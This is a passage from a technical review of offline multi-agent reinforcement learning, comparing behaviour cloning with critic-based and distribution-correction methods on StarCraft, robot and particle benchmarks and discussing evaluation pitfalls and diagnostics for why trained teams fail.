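On medium data, switching from a standard policy to flow matching raised behaviour cloning's score by more than four points, enough to match MACQL. Comparing a flow-based method only with standard cloning could therefore make a gain from flow matching look like a gain from the method's critic. On poor data, the better models made no difference. On the SMACv2 replay data, every method that used rewards beat every kind of cloning.

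MAC-Flow first clones the whole team's behaviour with one joint flow model. It then trains a separate policy for each agent to reproduce its part of the joint model's output, while also raising the value that a factorised critic predicts. Lee and colleagues prove that the value lost by separating the agents is at most proportional to the square root of the reproduction error, if the critic's value doesn't change too sharply with the actions. In the XOR game that error can't reach zero, because the joint model can use the same random noise to choose both actions, while each separate policy has only its own noise.

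VGM²P is closer to cloning. It labels a recorded action as good if the agent's critic rates it at least as highly as an action from the current policy. Each agent then clones all its data with the label as an extra input, and always sets the label to "good" when acting. On the poor data for 3m, a map with three Marines on each side, this raised the return from about 4 to 14.9. On the poor data for 8m, with eight Marines on each side, it scored 4.9, the same as plain cloning with flow matching. Pang and colleagues conclude that behaviour cloning alone isn't enough for complex settings such as SMACv2. Their proof that the labels lead to the best joint policy assumes that the recorded agents acted independently and that the joint value is the sum of the agents' individual values. Neither assumption holds for expert data in the XOR game.

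These two papers report identical scores for the methods they share, so they don't independently confirm each other's results. Lee and colleagues describe the ± figures as two standard deviations, but Pang and colleagues describe the same figures as one.

*MASTARS* (2026) improves the data instead of the learner. It trains a diffusion model on the recorded episodes, keeps each agent's part of an episode up to the moment that a value function rates highest, and regenerates the rest one agent at a time, so that each new part fits those already generated. A separate model of the environment then removes episodes that break its dynamics. Adding the new episodes raised CFCQL's average win rate on six SMAC datasets from 64% to 84%, and OMAR's from 60% to 86%. On SMACv2 the average win rate rose from 19% to 48%. The reliability of these gains is hard to judge because some of the paper's ± figures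 are too large to be standard deviations of a win rate (one is 0.17 ± 0.7). The main results don't include plain cloning, which might gain just as much from better episodes.

### Expert, medium and mixed data for the same maps

Jin and Montana (2026) present PLCQL in *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL*. It is a successor to SPaCQL that learns how many agents' actions to replace in each state. Their StarCraft results cover expert, medium and mixed data for the same four maps, so they show fairly directly how mixing affects cloning. Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained a much simpler method, IQL+CQL, on the same maps and grades of data in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*. In IQL+CQL, each agent learns its own critic with a conservative penalty, and there is no team critic. Each cell gives the percentage of battles won after training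 on expert, medium and mixed data, in that order.

| Map | Cloning | IQL+CQL | PLCQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 97 / 16 / 44 | 99 / 16 / 97 | 100 / 51 / 97 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 98 / 8 / 21 | 98 / 13 / 67 | 98 / 37 / 47 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 82 / 28 / 21 | 72 / 19 / 65 | 82 / 46 / 82 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 / 40 / 27 | 60 / 32 / 63 | 77 / 48 / 56 |

The mixed data appear to be an equal blend of the expert and medium data. On 5m_vs_6m, the mixed data's average return is 15.1, halfway between 18.2 for the expert data and 12.0 for the medium data.

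With expert data, cloning did as well as IQL+CQL on average, and PLCQL clearly beat cloning only on 6h_vs_8z. With mixed data, IQL+CQL won at least twice as often as cloning on every map. On 5m_vs_6m and 6h_vs_8z, cloning did worse with the mixed data than with the medium data alone, although half of the mixed episodes came from a much better team. The calculations for small games predict this result when separate clones combine actions from different teams. But even a single controller that switched between expert and medium play during a battle could lose most of its battles, because one stretch of bad play can decide the outcome. The win rates don't measure how much each effect contributed.

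Reweighting the data with a critic gave uneven results. AWAC, a form of weighted behaviour cloning, won 78% of battles when trained on the mixed data for 5m_vs_6m, compared with 21% for plain cloning. For 2s3z, it won 14%, compared with 44% for plain cloning.

The cloning figures may be mislabelled. Jin and Montana took their baseline scores from earlier papers, and Formanek and colleagues list almost exactly the same numbers under BCQ, so one of the labels must be wrong. PLCQL's results also varied widely between runs, which its averages don't show. On the mixed data for 3s_vs_5z it won 47% of battles on average with a standard deviation of 49 points, which is possible only if some runs won nearly every battle and others almost none.

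### Distribution correction on larger tasks

The ComaDICE experiments on SMACv2 used medium-quality data from teams trained online and included cloning on all 15 maps. With five Protoss units on each side, ComaDICE won 46.2% of battles, cloning 36.9%, OMAR 21.2%, BCQ 16.2% and CQL 10.0%. The table compares cloning, whose win rate averaged 22.1%, with each rival across all the maps.

| Rival | Maps where cloning won more | Equal | Maps where the rival won more | Rival's average win rate |
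|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 15 | 0 | 0 | 6.9% |
| CQL | 15 | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| OMAR | 13 | 0 | 2 | 12.9% |
| ICQ | 11 | 2 | 2 | 16.9% |
| OMIGA | 10 | 3 | 2 | 20.5% |
| ComaDICE | 0 | 1 | 14 | 27.0% |

Cloning outperformed all five conservative methods, and ComaDICE, which uses distribution correction, outperformed cloning. Its median lead was only 3.7 percentage points, and on most maps the lead was no larger than the spread between runs. The evidence for an advantage is that the differences all favoured ComaDICE. However, the experiments tried five values of ComaDICE's penalty strength, α, but ran the baselines with default settings.

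Lee and colleagues found the opposite order in the same game, with the conservative methods BCQ and MACQL both scoring well above a standard clone on all three of their SMACv2 datasets. With five Terran units on each side, cloning scored 7.3, MACQL 11.8 and BCQ 13.8. Their data came from OG-MARL, the collection that *Off-the-Grid MARL* introduced, and combined play of different quality. A method that uses rewards has more to gain from such data because it can distinguish good play from bad. The two experiments also used different code and measures (win rate in one, return in the other), so data quality may not explain the whole reversal. The claim that cloning beats conservative methods on SMACv2 therefore holds only for particular datasets and implementations.

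Matsunaga and colleagues tested AlberDICE in the Multi-Robot Warehouse, Google Research Football and StarCraft. A naive multi-agent extension of OptiDICE scored close to behaviour cloning in these tests, so correction weights alone seem to have added little. AlberDICE usually scored highest, but it differs from naive OptiDICE in more than its turn-taking, so its lead doesn't show that turn-taking was responsible. Together with ComaDICE's results, the lead does suggest that beating cloning consistently takes more than applying single-agent correction to joint actions.

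### Robot arms and human demonstrations

Most of these benchmarks use games, but *GCMRBench* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has 22 simulated tasks for two robot arms, with each arm as a separate agent. Most of its expert data comes from well-trained agents with noise added to their actions. Its medium data comes from agents that succeeded 30% to 60% of the time, also with added noise. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts over five training runs.

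| Task | Data | Cloning | OMIGA | InSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Good | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Lift | Medium | 42 | 45 | 48 |
| Insert, with changing goals | Good | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Insert, with changing goals | Medium | 34 | 37 | 60 |
| Reach several targets in order | Good | 90 | 88 | 65 |
| Reach several targets in order | Medium | 34 | 45 | 49 |
| Stack in turn | Good, guided by human experts | 83 | 76 | 40 |
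| Stack in turn | Expert and random, mixed | 18 | 12 | 12 |

Cloning had the highest or joint highest average on every good dataset here, and InSPO had the highest on every medium one. Neither reward-based method beat cloning on the mixture of expert and random data, where using rewards should help most. All three methods performed badly on that mixture, and the differences between them were smaller than the spread between runs. Li and colleagues also report that success rates often peaked during training and then fell.

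None of these experiments trains on logs from a working human or industrial team, although such logs are the main practical reason for training offline. The human-guided stacking data come closest to a record of people working together. Real logs could contain staff changes, missing records and informal agreements that no observation captures. Teams trained in a simulator don't produce data like that, so it's unclear whether the rankings would carry over to real logs.

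### The 2024 audit

Formanek and colleagues began their audit with five well-known papers, which introduced ICQ, OMAR, CFCQL, OMIGA and the sequence model MADT. No StarCraft map appeared in all five. Each paper compared its method with a multi-agent version of conservative Q-learning, usually under a name such as "MACQL", but the algorithm was not the same in every paper. To show that this matters, Formanek and colleagues added the same conservative penalty to QMIX and to MADDPG. Both versions could fairly be called MACQL, but the MADDPG version was better on 8m and the QMIX version was better on 5m_vs_6m.

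Published scores for MACQL vary accordingly. In the CFCQL paper, MACQL trained on expert data won 1% of battles on 5m_vs_6m. In the audit, IQL+CQL won 72% with the same data and no team critic. A method's large lead over "MACQL" may therefore be weak evidence about conservative learning.

For the audit's main test, Formanek and colleagues trained simple methods on the original datasets and compared the results with the scores in the original papers. Rerunning the published methods would have been a more direct check, but much of the code was missing or incomplete. Some data were also unavailable because of a broken link and a failed download, and one dataset was never public. That left 47 datasets, some of which required the original papers' modified versions of the games. The researchers trained each simple method ten times, measured the return at the end of training and applied a statistical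 test. On 35 of the 47 datasets, the better of their simple methods matched or beat the best published result.

The audit showed that simple methods with critics could match complicated ones, but not that cloning without regard to rewards was good enough. The StarCraft scores behind the count come from IQL+CQL, which matched or beat the best published method on 19 of 28 datasets. The scores for tasks with continuous actions come from two methods that each train a critic, one of which adds a cloning penalty.

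Formanek and colleagues compared IQL+CQL with plain behaviour cloning on nine OG-MARL datasets and found that IQL+CQL usually did better. They recorded both the return at the end of training and the highest return during training.

| Map and data | Cloning, final | Cloning, highest | IQL+CQL, final | IQL+CQL, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m, good | 14.94 | 19.60 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 8m, medium | 10.65 | 11.32 | 19.10 | 20.00 |
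| 8m, poor | 5.35 | 5.59 | 4.85 | 5.06 |
| 2s3z, good | 18.18 | 19.44 | 19.60 | 20.03 |
| 2s3z, medium | 13.14 | 13.99 | 15.79 | 18.04 |
| 2s3z, poor | 6.42 | 8.16 | 7.85 | 9.47 |
| 5m_vs_6m, good | 15.67 | 17.88 | 16.19 | 17.87 |
| 5m_vs_6m, medium | 10.92 | 14.22 | 15.78 | 17.65 |
| 5m_vs_6m, poor | 7.33 | 8.38 | 10.87 | 12.21 |

IQL+CQL led on eight of the nine datasets, and five of these leads were statistically significant according to the audit. The advantage was greatest on medium data, where it helps to separate the good parts of an episode from the bad. There was less to gain on good data, and the poor data for 8m may have contained too little good play.

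MAC-Flow's lead in Lee and colleagues' comparison would have looked much smaller against a stronger conservative baseline. On the medium data for 8m, MAC-Flow scored 19.4 and MACQL 15.5, but IQL+CQL had scored 19.1 in the audit. On the good and medium data for the three maps in both papers, MAC-Flow's average was only about 0.7 points above that of IQL+CQL. Its advantage was larger on poor data, at about two points. The two papers used different training code, so such small gaps aren't reliable.

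The audit has weaknesses of its own. It compared new runs with numbers copied from papers, which is valid only if both use the same scale. For one simulated robot dataset, it reports 719 for a simple method against a published best of 59.5, and a difference in scaling seems a more likely explanation than a twelvefold improvement. Choosing the better of two simple methods on each continuous dataset also favours the simple methods. Formanek and colleagues generally kept their settings fixed within each environment, but they adjusted one setting of MADDPG with CQL separately for each type of robot.

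### How the test can decide the winner

The choice of when to stop training can reverse a ranking. Formanek and colleagues trained behaviour cloning and QMIX with CQL ten times each on the medium data for 8m. QMIX with CQL was ahead at 25,000 training steps, but its performance then deteriorated, and behaviour cloning was ahead at 50,000.

Choosing the best stopping point requires running the team in its environment, which offline training is supposed to avoid. Cloning benefits from this choice too. On the good data for 8m, its final return was five points below IQL+CQL's, but its highest return was only 0.4 points below. A fair comparison therefore has to fix training length in advance or give every method the same number of trial runs to choose when to stop.

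If researchers try five settings of their own method in the real game and report the best, they are using information that an offline learner wouldn't have. Competing methods run with default settings don't get this advantage. Default settings probably hurt plain cloning less than conservative methods or distribution correction, because cloning has no penalty strength to tune. This alone could put it ahead of conservative methods that nobody tuned.

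Small leads are unreliable when each method is trained only a few times. If the returns of two methods each have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, one method has to lead by about 2.9 points to pass the usual 95% test with five runs each, or by 1.9 points with ten. Many leads in StarCraft tables are smaller than 1.9 points. When Formanek and colleagues applied such a test to the published scores for OMAR, OMIGA and CFCQL, they found the new method significantly better than all the methods it was compared with on only 15 of 68 datasets.

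Authors also run most of the baselines in their papers themselves, and a weak baseline implementation makes a new method look better. BCQ's results in Lee and colleagues' comparison look suspicious for this reason. BCQ stays close to the data, so with good data it should play roughly like a behaviour-cloned policy, but it averaged 4.7, against 16.7 for standard behaviour cloning. On the 2c_vs_64zg map, Lee and colleagues reported 10.1 for BCQ with OG-MARL's good data, while OMIGA's developers reported 19.1 with their own good dataset.

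Results on the same map aren't always comparable, because the datasets can differ. The "good" or "expert" data for 5m_vs_6m have an average return of 16.6 in OG-MARL, a perfect 20.0 in the OMIGA collection and 18.2 in the CFCQL collection. The OMIGA data also come from a modified version of the game, so a team trained on them can't be tested fairly in the standard one. After training on the OMIGA expert data, all five methods in the OMIGA paper scored between 7.4 and 8.3, barely more than they scored with poor data. IQL+CQL reached 12.4, still far below the average return of its training data. When all the methods fail this badly, their ranking is little evidence of how well they would handle good data.

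Formanek and colleagues proposed a standard procedure to prevent these problems. They recommended that researchers use at least two or three environments and, where possible, existing datasets, including one of good quality and one of mixed quality. Researchers should compare their method with at least three or four baselines, usually including behaviour cloning, and publish the code for any baseline they write. Every method should train for the same fixed time in a given environment. Researchers should then report the final return over ten training runs, with 32 test episodes in each evaluation, and test whether the differences between methods are significant.

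Later papers have adopted the parts of the advice that make results easier to compare. Lee and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both use OG-MARL data, more than one environment and several kinds of cloning. Jin and Montana reuse established datasets with a range of quality levels, and Li and colleagues include both cloning and mixed data. The statistical advice has had less effect. Khan and colleagues, Jin and Montana, and Li and colleagues each used five training runs, while Lee and colleagues and Pang and colleagues used six. Pang and colleagues tested each team on ten episodes instead of 32. In most of the main tables, the highest average is still in bold, whether or not its lead could be due to chance.

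## Measurements of why trained teams fail

A low win rate does not show whether a team failed because its agents chose incompatible actions or because they learned from an inaccurate critic. A few studies separate such causes by measuring the joint actions a trained team picks, the values its critic assigns, or the weights its correction method computes.

### How often trained teams leave the data

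Matsunaga and colleagues designed AlberDICE to avoid out-of-distribution joint actions, so they also measured how often it picks them. Their detector uses two networks, each of which takes a state and a joint action as input. The first network, $f$, has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. The second, $h$, learns to reproduce those outputs on the recorded data. It has had no practice on unfamiliar inputs, so the squared difference

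$$U(s,\mathbf a)=\lVert f(s,\mathbf a)-h(s,\mathbf a)\rVert^2$$

tends to be small for pairs like those in the data and large for others. Matsunaga and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of $U$ over the recorded pairs, which means that 0.1% of the data itself counts as out-of-distribution. They then gave each trained team the recorded states and counted how often its joint action exceeded the threshold. The table shows these rates beside the teams' success rates on two StarCraft maps with eight agents each.

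| Method | 8m_vs_9m, out-of-distribution | 8m_vs_9m, success | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, out-of-distribution | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.3% | 0.45 |
| OptiDICE, extended naively | 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.3% | 0.42 |
| MADTKD | 1.7% | 0.14 | 0.8% | 0.18 |
| AlberDICE | 4.8% | 0.67 | 1.6% | 0.63 |
| OMAR | 16.5% | 0.45 | 5.7% | 0.60 |
| ICQ | 54.7% | 0.12 | 26.2% | 0.31 |

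On 8m_vs_9m, cloning's rate equals the dataset's, so by this measure the cloned policies stay entirely within the dataset. The naive version of OptiDICE has the same rates as cloning, and its success is also close to cloning's.

On 8m_vs_9m, more than half of ICQ's joint actions were unfamiliar, and it won only 12% of battles, although its results varied widely between runs. AlberDICE picked unfamiliar joint actions 48 times as often as cloning on that map, yet won far more battles. MADTKD stayed much closer to the data than AlberDICE and did worse than cloning on both maps. Staying near the data protects a team from ICQ's kind of failure, but it doesn't guarantee that the team plays well.

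Many of AlberDICE's unfamiliar joint actions must be harmless. If a battle lasted 50 steps and each joint action had an independent 4.8% chance of being unfamiliar, about 91% of battles would include at least one unfamiliar action, yet the team won 67% of its battles. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) supports this for single agents. It sorts the actions a policy proposes during training into actions within the data, beneficial actions outside it and harmful actions outside it. On medium and medium-replay data, beneficial unseen actions far outnumbered harmful ones. On medium-expert data they were about equally common, because the data already contained expert behaviour and left less room for improvement.

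Matsunaga and colleagues' test uses recorded states, so it can't show what a clone does after its own mistakes lead it to new states. The detector may also miss a new combination of familiar actions, since a network that reproduces $f$ well on similar inputs may also reproduce it well on that combination. Swapping one agent's action between two records with similar states would show how sensitive the detector is. Without such a check, cloning's low rate could mean either that these maps have few rival conventions or that the detector misses some mismatches.

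### Critics that overestimate

A critic usually learns from a target that contains its own prediction:

$$y = r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

The policy $\pi$ favours actions that the critic overrates, so the critic trains on its own errors. If each target is too high by 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the errors add up to an overestimate of 100. *B3C* (Kim and Sycara, 2026) argues that this is worse for teams because the critic has to evaluate all the agents' new actions together, and the data are unlikely to contain that combination.

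A predator-prey experiment used three, six and nine agents, with each dataset's returns scaled by their average. The target values of a critic-based method that penalised departures from the recorded actions diverged faster as the number of agents grew. In the same study's tests on simulated robots, the team's return fell at about the time the values began to diverge.

Jin and Montana measured a related quantity, the critic's uncertainty, by training several critics on the same data and taking the standard deviation of their predictions. In Cooperative Navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. On random data, the standard deviation was lower when the target changed only one agent's action and kept the others as recorded than when it changed all of them. On expert data, the two were similar for most of training. Teams trained by changing one action at a time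 scored 77.7 on random data, compared with 62.2 for teams trained by changing all of them, but 97.2 compared with 112 on expert data. Changing one action at a time can reduce the critic's uncertainty, but it can also miss improvements that require several agents to change together. The standard deviation is also an incomplete measure of error, because all the critics may overestimate the value of the same action.

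Runaway values can come from the critic's structure as well as from too many unfamiliar actions. Lee and colleagues' *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* compares three kinds of critic trained on expert data for a walking robot with two agents. Separate critics and a simple sum of the agents' values remained stable. With a mixing network like QMIX's, the values grew exponentially and the critic's training error rose by several orders of magnitude. The mixing network allows an error in one agent's value to affect the training of the others. In the paper's simplified analysis, errors grow when the discount factor multiplied by the network's largest amplification exceeds 1. The policy's updates then depend more on the size of the values than on which action is better.

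The repair divides the critic's training error by the typical spread of its values in each batch. This stopped the growth without changing the critic's intended solution, and the team's returns became comparable to those in the expert data. But stabilising the critic doesn't make every way of using it safe. Across 16,384 training runs with different design choices, behaviour cloning weighted by the critic gave steadier results than maximising the critic's values under an imitation penalty, which can select actions outside the recorded data.

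### Heavy imitation as the price of stability

An imitation penalty can also keep a critic from diverging, but it ties the team to the quality of its data. Kim and Sycara examined a team version of TD3+BC, a single-agent method that adds behaviour cloning to an ordinary critic-based algorithm. Each agent has a deterministic policy, and the team minimises

$$\mathbb E_D\left[-\frac{\alpha}{\overline{|Q|}}\,Q(s,\pi(s))+\beta\sum_i\big(\pi_i(o_i)-a_i\big)^2\right],$$

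where $\overline{|Q|}$ is the average size of the critic's values. In this formula, $\alpha$ sets the influence of the critic and $\beta$ the influence of imitation. In published results, the team's return stayed close to the average return in its data. Increasing $\alpha$ sometimes improved it, but the critic often diverged.

Kim and Sycara's remedy, critic clipping, limits the prediction inside the target:

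$$y=r+\gamma\min\big[Q(s',\pi(s')),\ M R_{\max}\big].$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest return of any recorded episode, and $M$ is usually 1. The cap stops the critic from training on arbitrarily large predictions, so the policy can rely on the critic more. The team can still earn more than $R_{\max}$.

The next table separates the effect of clipping from that of changing $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Scores are scaled so that the random data average 0 and the expert data average 100. In Predator-Prey, three predators chase one prey; in World, four predators chase two prey that can hide in forests. The ± values show the spread over five training runs.

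| Task and data | Average in the data | Published settings | New settings | New settings and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation, random | 0 | 9.8 ± 4.9 | 72.6 ± 7.0 | 73.3 ± 6.6 |
| Predator-Prey, medium | 48.9 | 65.1 ± 29.5 | 91.3 ± 35.7 | 104.3 ± 11.9 |
| World, random | 0 | 2.8 ± 5.5 | 98.3 ± 49.7 | 101.0 ± 16.8 |
| World, expert | 100 | 110.3 ± 21.3 | 120.7 ± 17.9 | 124.3 ± 5.1 |
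| Average of all 12 datasets | 39 | 48 | 90 | 94 |

Most of the improvement came from the new settings, which raised the average score by about 41 points. Clipping added about four points, but it more clearly improved consistency by removing many of the worst runs. On World's random data, for example, it cut the spread in scores by two-thirds.

The chosen settings also show that the right amount of imitation depends on the data. For the clipped method, $\beta$ was 1 in every run on expert data and at most 0.01 in every run on random data. Kim and Sycara list separate settings for each of the five runs on every dataset, so these scores show what the method can achieve with good tuning, not how it would perform on a new dataset.

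Clipping also leaves room for large errors. An episode that earns 1 point at each of 1,000 steps has a total return of 1,000, but with $\gamma=0.99$ its discounted value is never above 100, so a cap of 1,000 would allow a tenfold overestimate. Nor can the cap correct how the critic ranks actions whose estimated values are below it.

The results on mixed data show that stabilising the critic isn't enough. Kim and Sycara recorded expert and medium teams controlling two simulated robots, with each agent having only a partial view. They trained a method with a non-linear factorised critic on the expert data, the medium data and both combined.

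| Robot and data | Average return in the data | Imitation penalty only | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 3,766 | 3,748 | 3,761 |
| HalfCheetah, weaker medium | 1,224 | 1,284 | 2,188 |
| HalfCheetah, both | 2,486 | 1,106 | 1,103 |
| Swimmer, expert | 431 | 424 | 430 |
| Swimmer, weaker medium | 143 | 77 | 155 |
| Swimmer, both | 287 | 213 | 212 |

On HalfCheetah, the clipped team did worse when trained on both datasets than on either one alone. None of the seven methods compared reached half the average return of the combined data. One possible reason is the squared imitation penalty, which pulls each agent towards the average of the expert's action and the medium team's, an action that neither team may ever have taken. But a cap below $R_{\max}$ improved the result, so overestimation probably contributed too. The comparison doesn't include plain cloning, so it doesn't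 show whether imitation alone would have lost as much.

### Checking what correction weights measure

Kim and colleagues also tested how semi-gradient training changes the meaning of correction weights for a single agent. They randomly generated decision problems small enough to calculate every frequency exactly, and averaged two measurements over 300 runs.

The first measures how far the weighted frequencies violate the flow constraint, by adding up the gaps between arrivals and departures over all states. The second checks whether the weights merely compare action choices within each state. If they do, their average under the data's policy is 1 in every state:

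$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,\pi_D(a\mid s)=1.$$

The original OptiDICE satisfied the flow constraint. Its semi-gradient version violated the constraint but passed the second check, as Kim and colleagues' theorem predicts. With suitable settings, the policies from both versions achieved similar returns, so comparing returns would not have shown that only one version satisfied the constraint.

The difference does matter when the weights are used to predict a policy's return. Suppose half the recorded steps come from a state where the reward is always 1 and half from a state where it is always 0. A new policy that stays in the first state has a true average reward of 1. Weights based only on comparing actions within a state leave the data's mix of states unchanged, so the prediction is 0.5.

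Kim and colleagues' repair keeps the within-state weights and solves a second optimisation problem for the missing state weights. The product of the two satisfies the flow constraint. The repair requires two additional networks. It reduced the typical error in predicted return on three simulated robots: from 90.6 to 20.7 on Hopper, from 87.6 to 26.4 on HalfCheetah and from 111.6 to 9.2 on Walker2d.

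The repaired weights were also used in 38 tasks that limit how much unsafe behaviour an agent may show. The resulting method stayed within the limit on all of them, with average rewards of 0.40, 0.54 and 0.62 in the three groups of tasks. Cloning only the safe episodes earned 0.35, 0.49 and 0.45 but exceeded the limit on eight tasks. Accurate weights were essential in these tasks, but cloning still came fairly close on reward in the first two groups.

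The flow constraint has the same form for a team, so a method such as ComaDICE could be tested the same way in a small game with known transitions. The finding that the shortcut does little harm to returns may not hold for teams. An agent with a partial view might confuse a state that only poor teams reach with one on the expert's route, and copy an action from the wrong situation. State weights would reduce the influence of such samples.

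A team's predicted return can also be wrong when its weights are exact. In the original XOR game, the predicted reward with exact weights is 1, but separate clones earn only 1/2.

### When correction turns into cloning

*Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a DICE method from 2020 and found that it had little advantage over behaviour cloning. ValueDice learns from a single agent's expert demonstrations by matching the expert's visit frequencies. It had appeared to beat behaviour cloning offline with only one expert episode. The 2022 paper pointed out that ValueDice's offline objective covers only states in the expert's record, so it gives no guidance about what to do in other states.

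They proved that cloning's solution is also optimal for ValueDice when the discount factor is zero and each state has its own table entry. For a related method that minimises the absolute differences between frequencies, they proved that cloning's solution is the only optimum when the data contain one expert episode. They expected ValueDice to behave similarly with an ordinary discount factor, but didn't prove it. In their experiments, ValueDice's policy also came to fit the recorded actions closely, as a cloned policy does.

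ValueDice's apparent advantage over plain cloning came largely from regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Plain cloning did well early in training, then got worse as it overfitted. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large network parameters, brought its performance close to ValueDice's and the expert's. ValueDice already had a regulariser and performed poorly when it was removed.

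The tasks also suited cloning because the simulated robots moved almost deterministically and always started in similar positions. A clone that copied one complete episode accurately was therefore unlikely to reach an unfamiliar state. When Li and colleagues kept only one in twenty steps from ten expert episodes, ValueDice failed even though it could interact with the environment, while another distribution-matching method succeeded. They attributed the failure to unstable optimisation.

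These results don't mean that OptiDICE or ComaDICE must reduce to cloning on mixed data, because those methods can use recorded rewards to weight samples differently, while ValueDice had only expert data. But teams whose agents learn by weighted cloning still lack guidance in unrecorded states, and cloning still needs to be regularised as carefully as the method it is compared with. If a team experiment applies weight decay only to the corrected method, some of that method's apparent advantage could come from regularisation rather than correction.

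### Telling the failures apart

A high rate of unseen joint actions does not by itself show why a team failed. Separate clones can produce these actions by mixing conventions, and a critic can produce them by overrating actions outside the data. The factorised critics in the XOR game also produce them, without runaway growth in their values. To distinguish these causes, a new experiment has to change one part of the system at a time or compare the system's predictions with the team's actual returns.

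Some causes of failure are present even when the critic and the weights look normal. In best response under data, for example, each agent trains against teammates who, as Hedman and colleagues put it, don't adapt. Replacing the teammates' recorded actions with actions from their current policies in a trial update would reveal this, because the direction of improvement would change.

The tests in the table that require the team's actual return use a simulator. Several causes can occur together, so a positive result on one row doesn't rule out the other causes.

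| Suspected cause | Observation that would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Mismatched separate choices | The return rises sharply when a single controller learns from the same weighted data and samples the whole joint action |
| Critic overestimation | The critic predicts much more than the team's actual discounted return, and the gap widens as the return falls |
| A factorised critic that can't represent the task | Its error stays high on recorded joint actions, or it overrates a missing one, while an unrestricted critic trained on all the joint actions ranks them correctly |
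| Too much imitation | The critic's predictions are accurate, the return stays near the data's average, and a weaker imitation penalty improves it |
| Weights that ignore visit frequencies | The weights violate the flow constraint but average 1 within each state, and adding state weights improves the policy |
| Weights concentrated on too few samples | The effective sample size is small, and removing a few heavily weighted episodes changes the policy substantially |
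| Correction that has become cloning | With the same regularisation, the corrected and cloned policies choose nearly the same actions in recorded states |
| Overfitting | The policy predicts its training actions better over time but predicts actions in held-out episodes worse |
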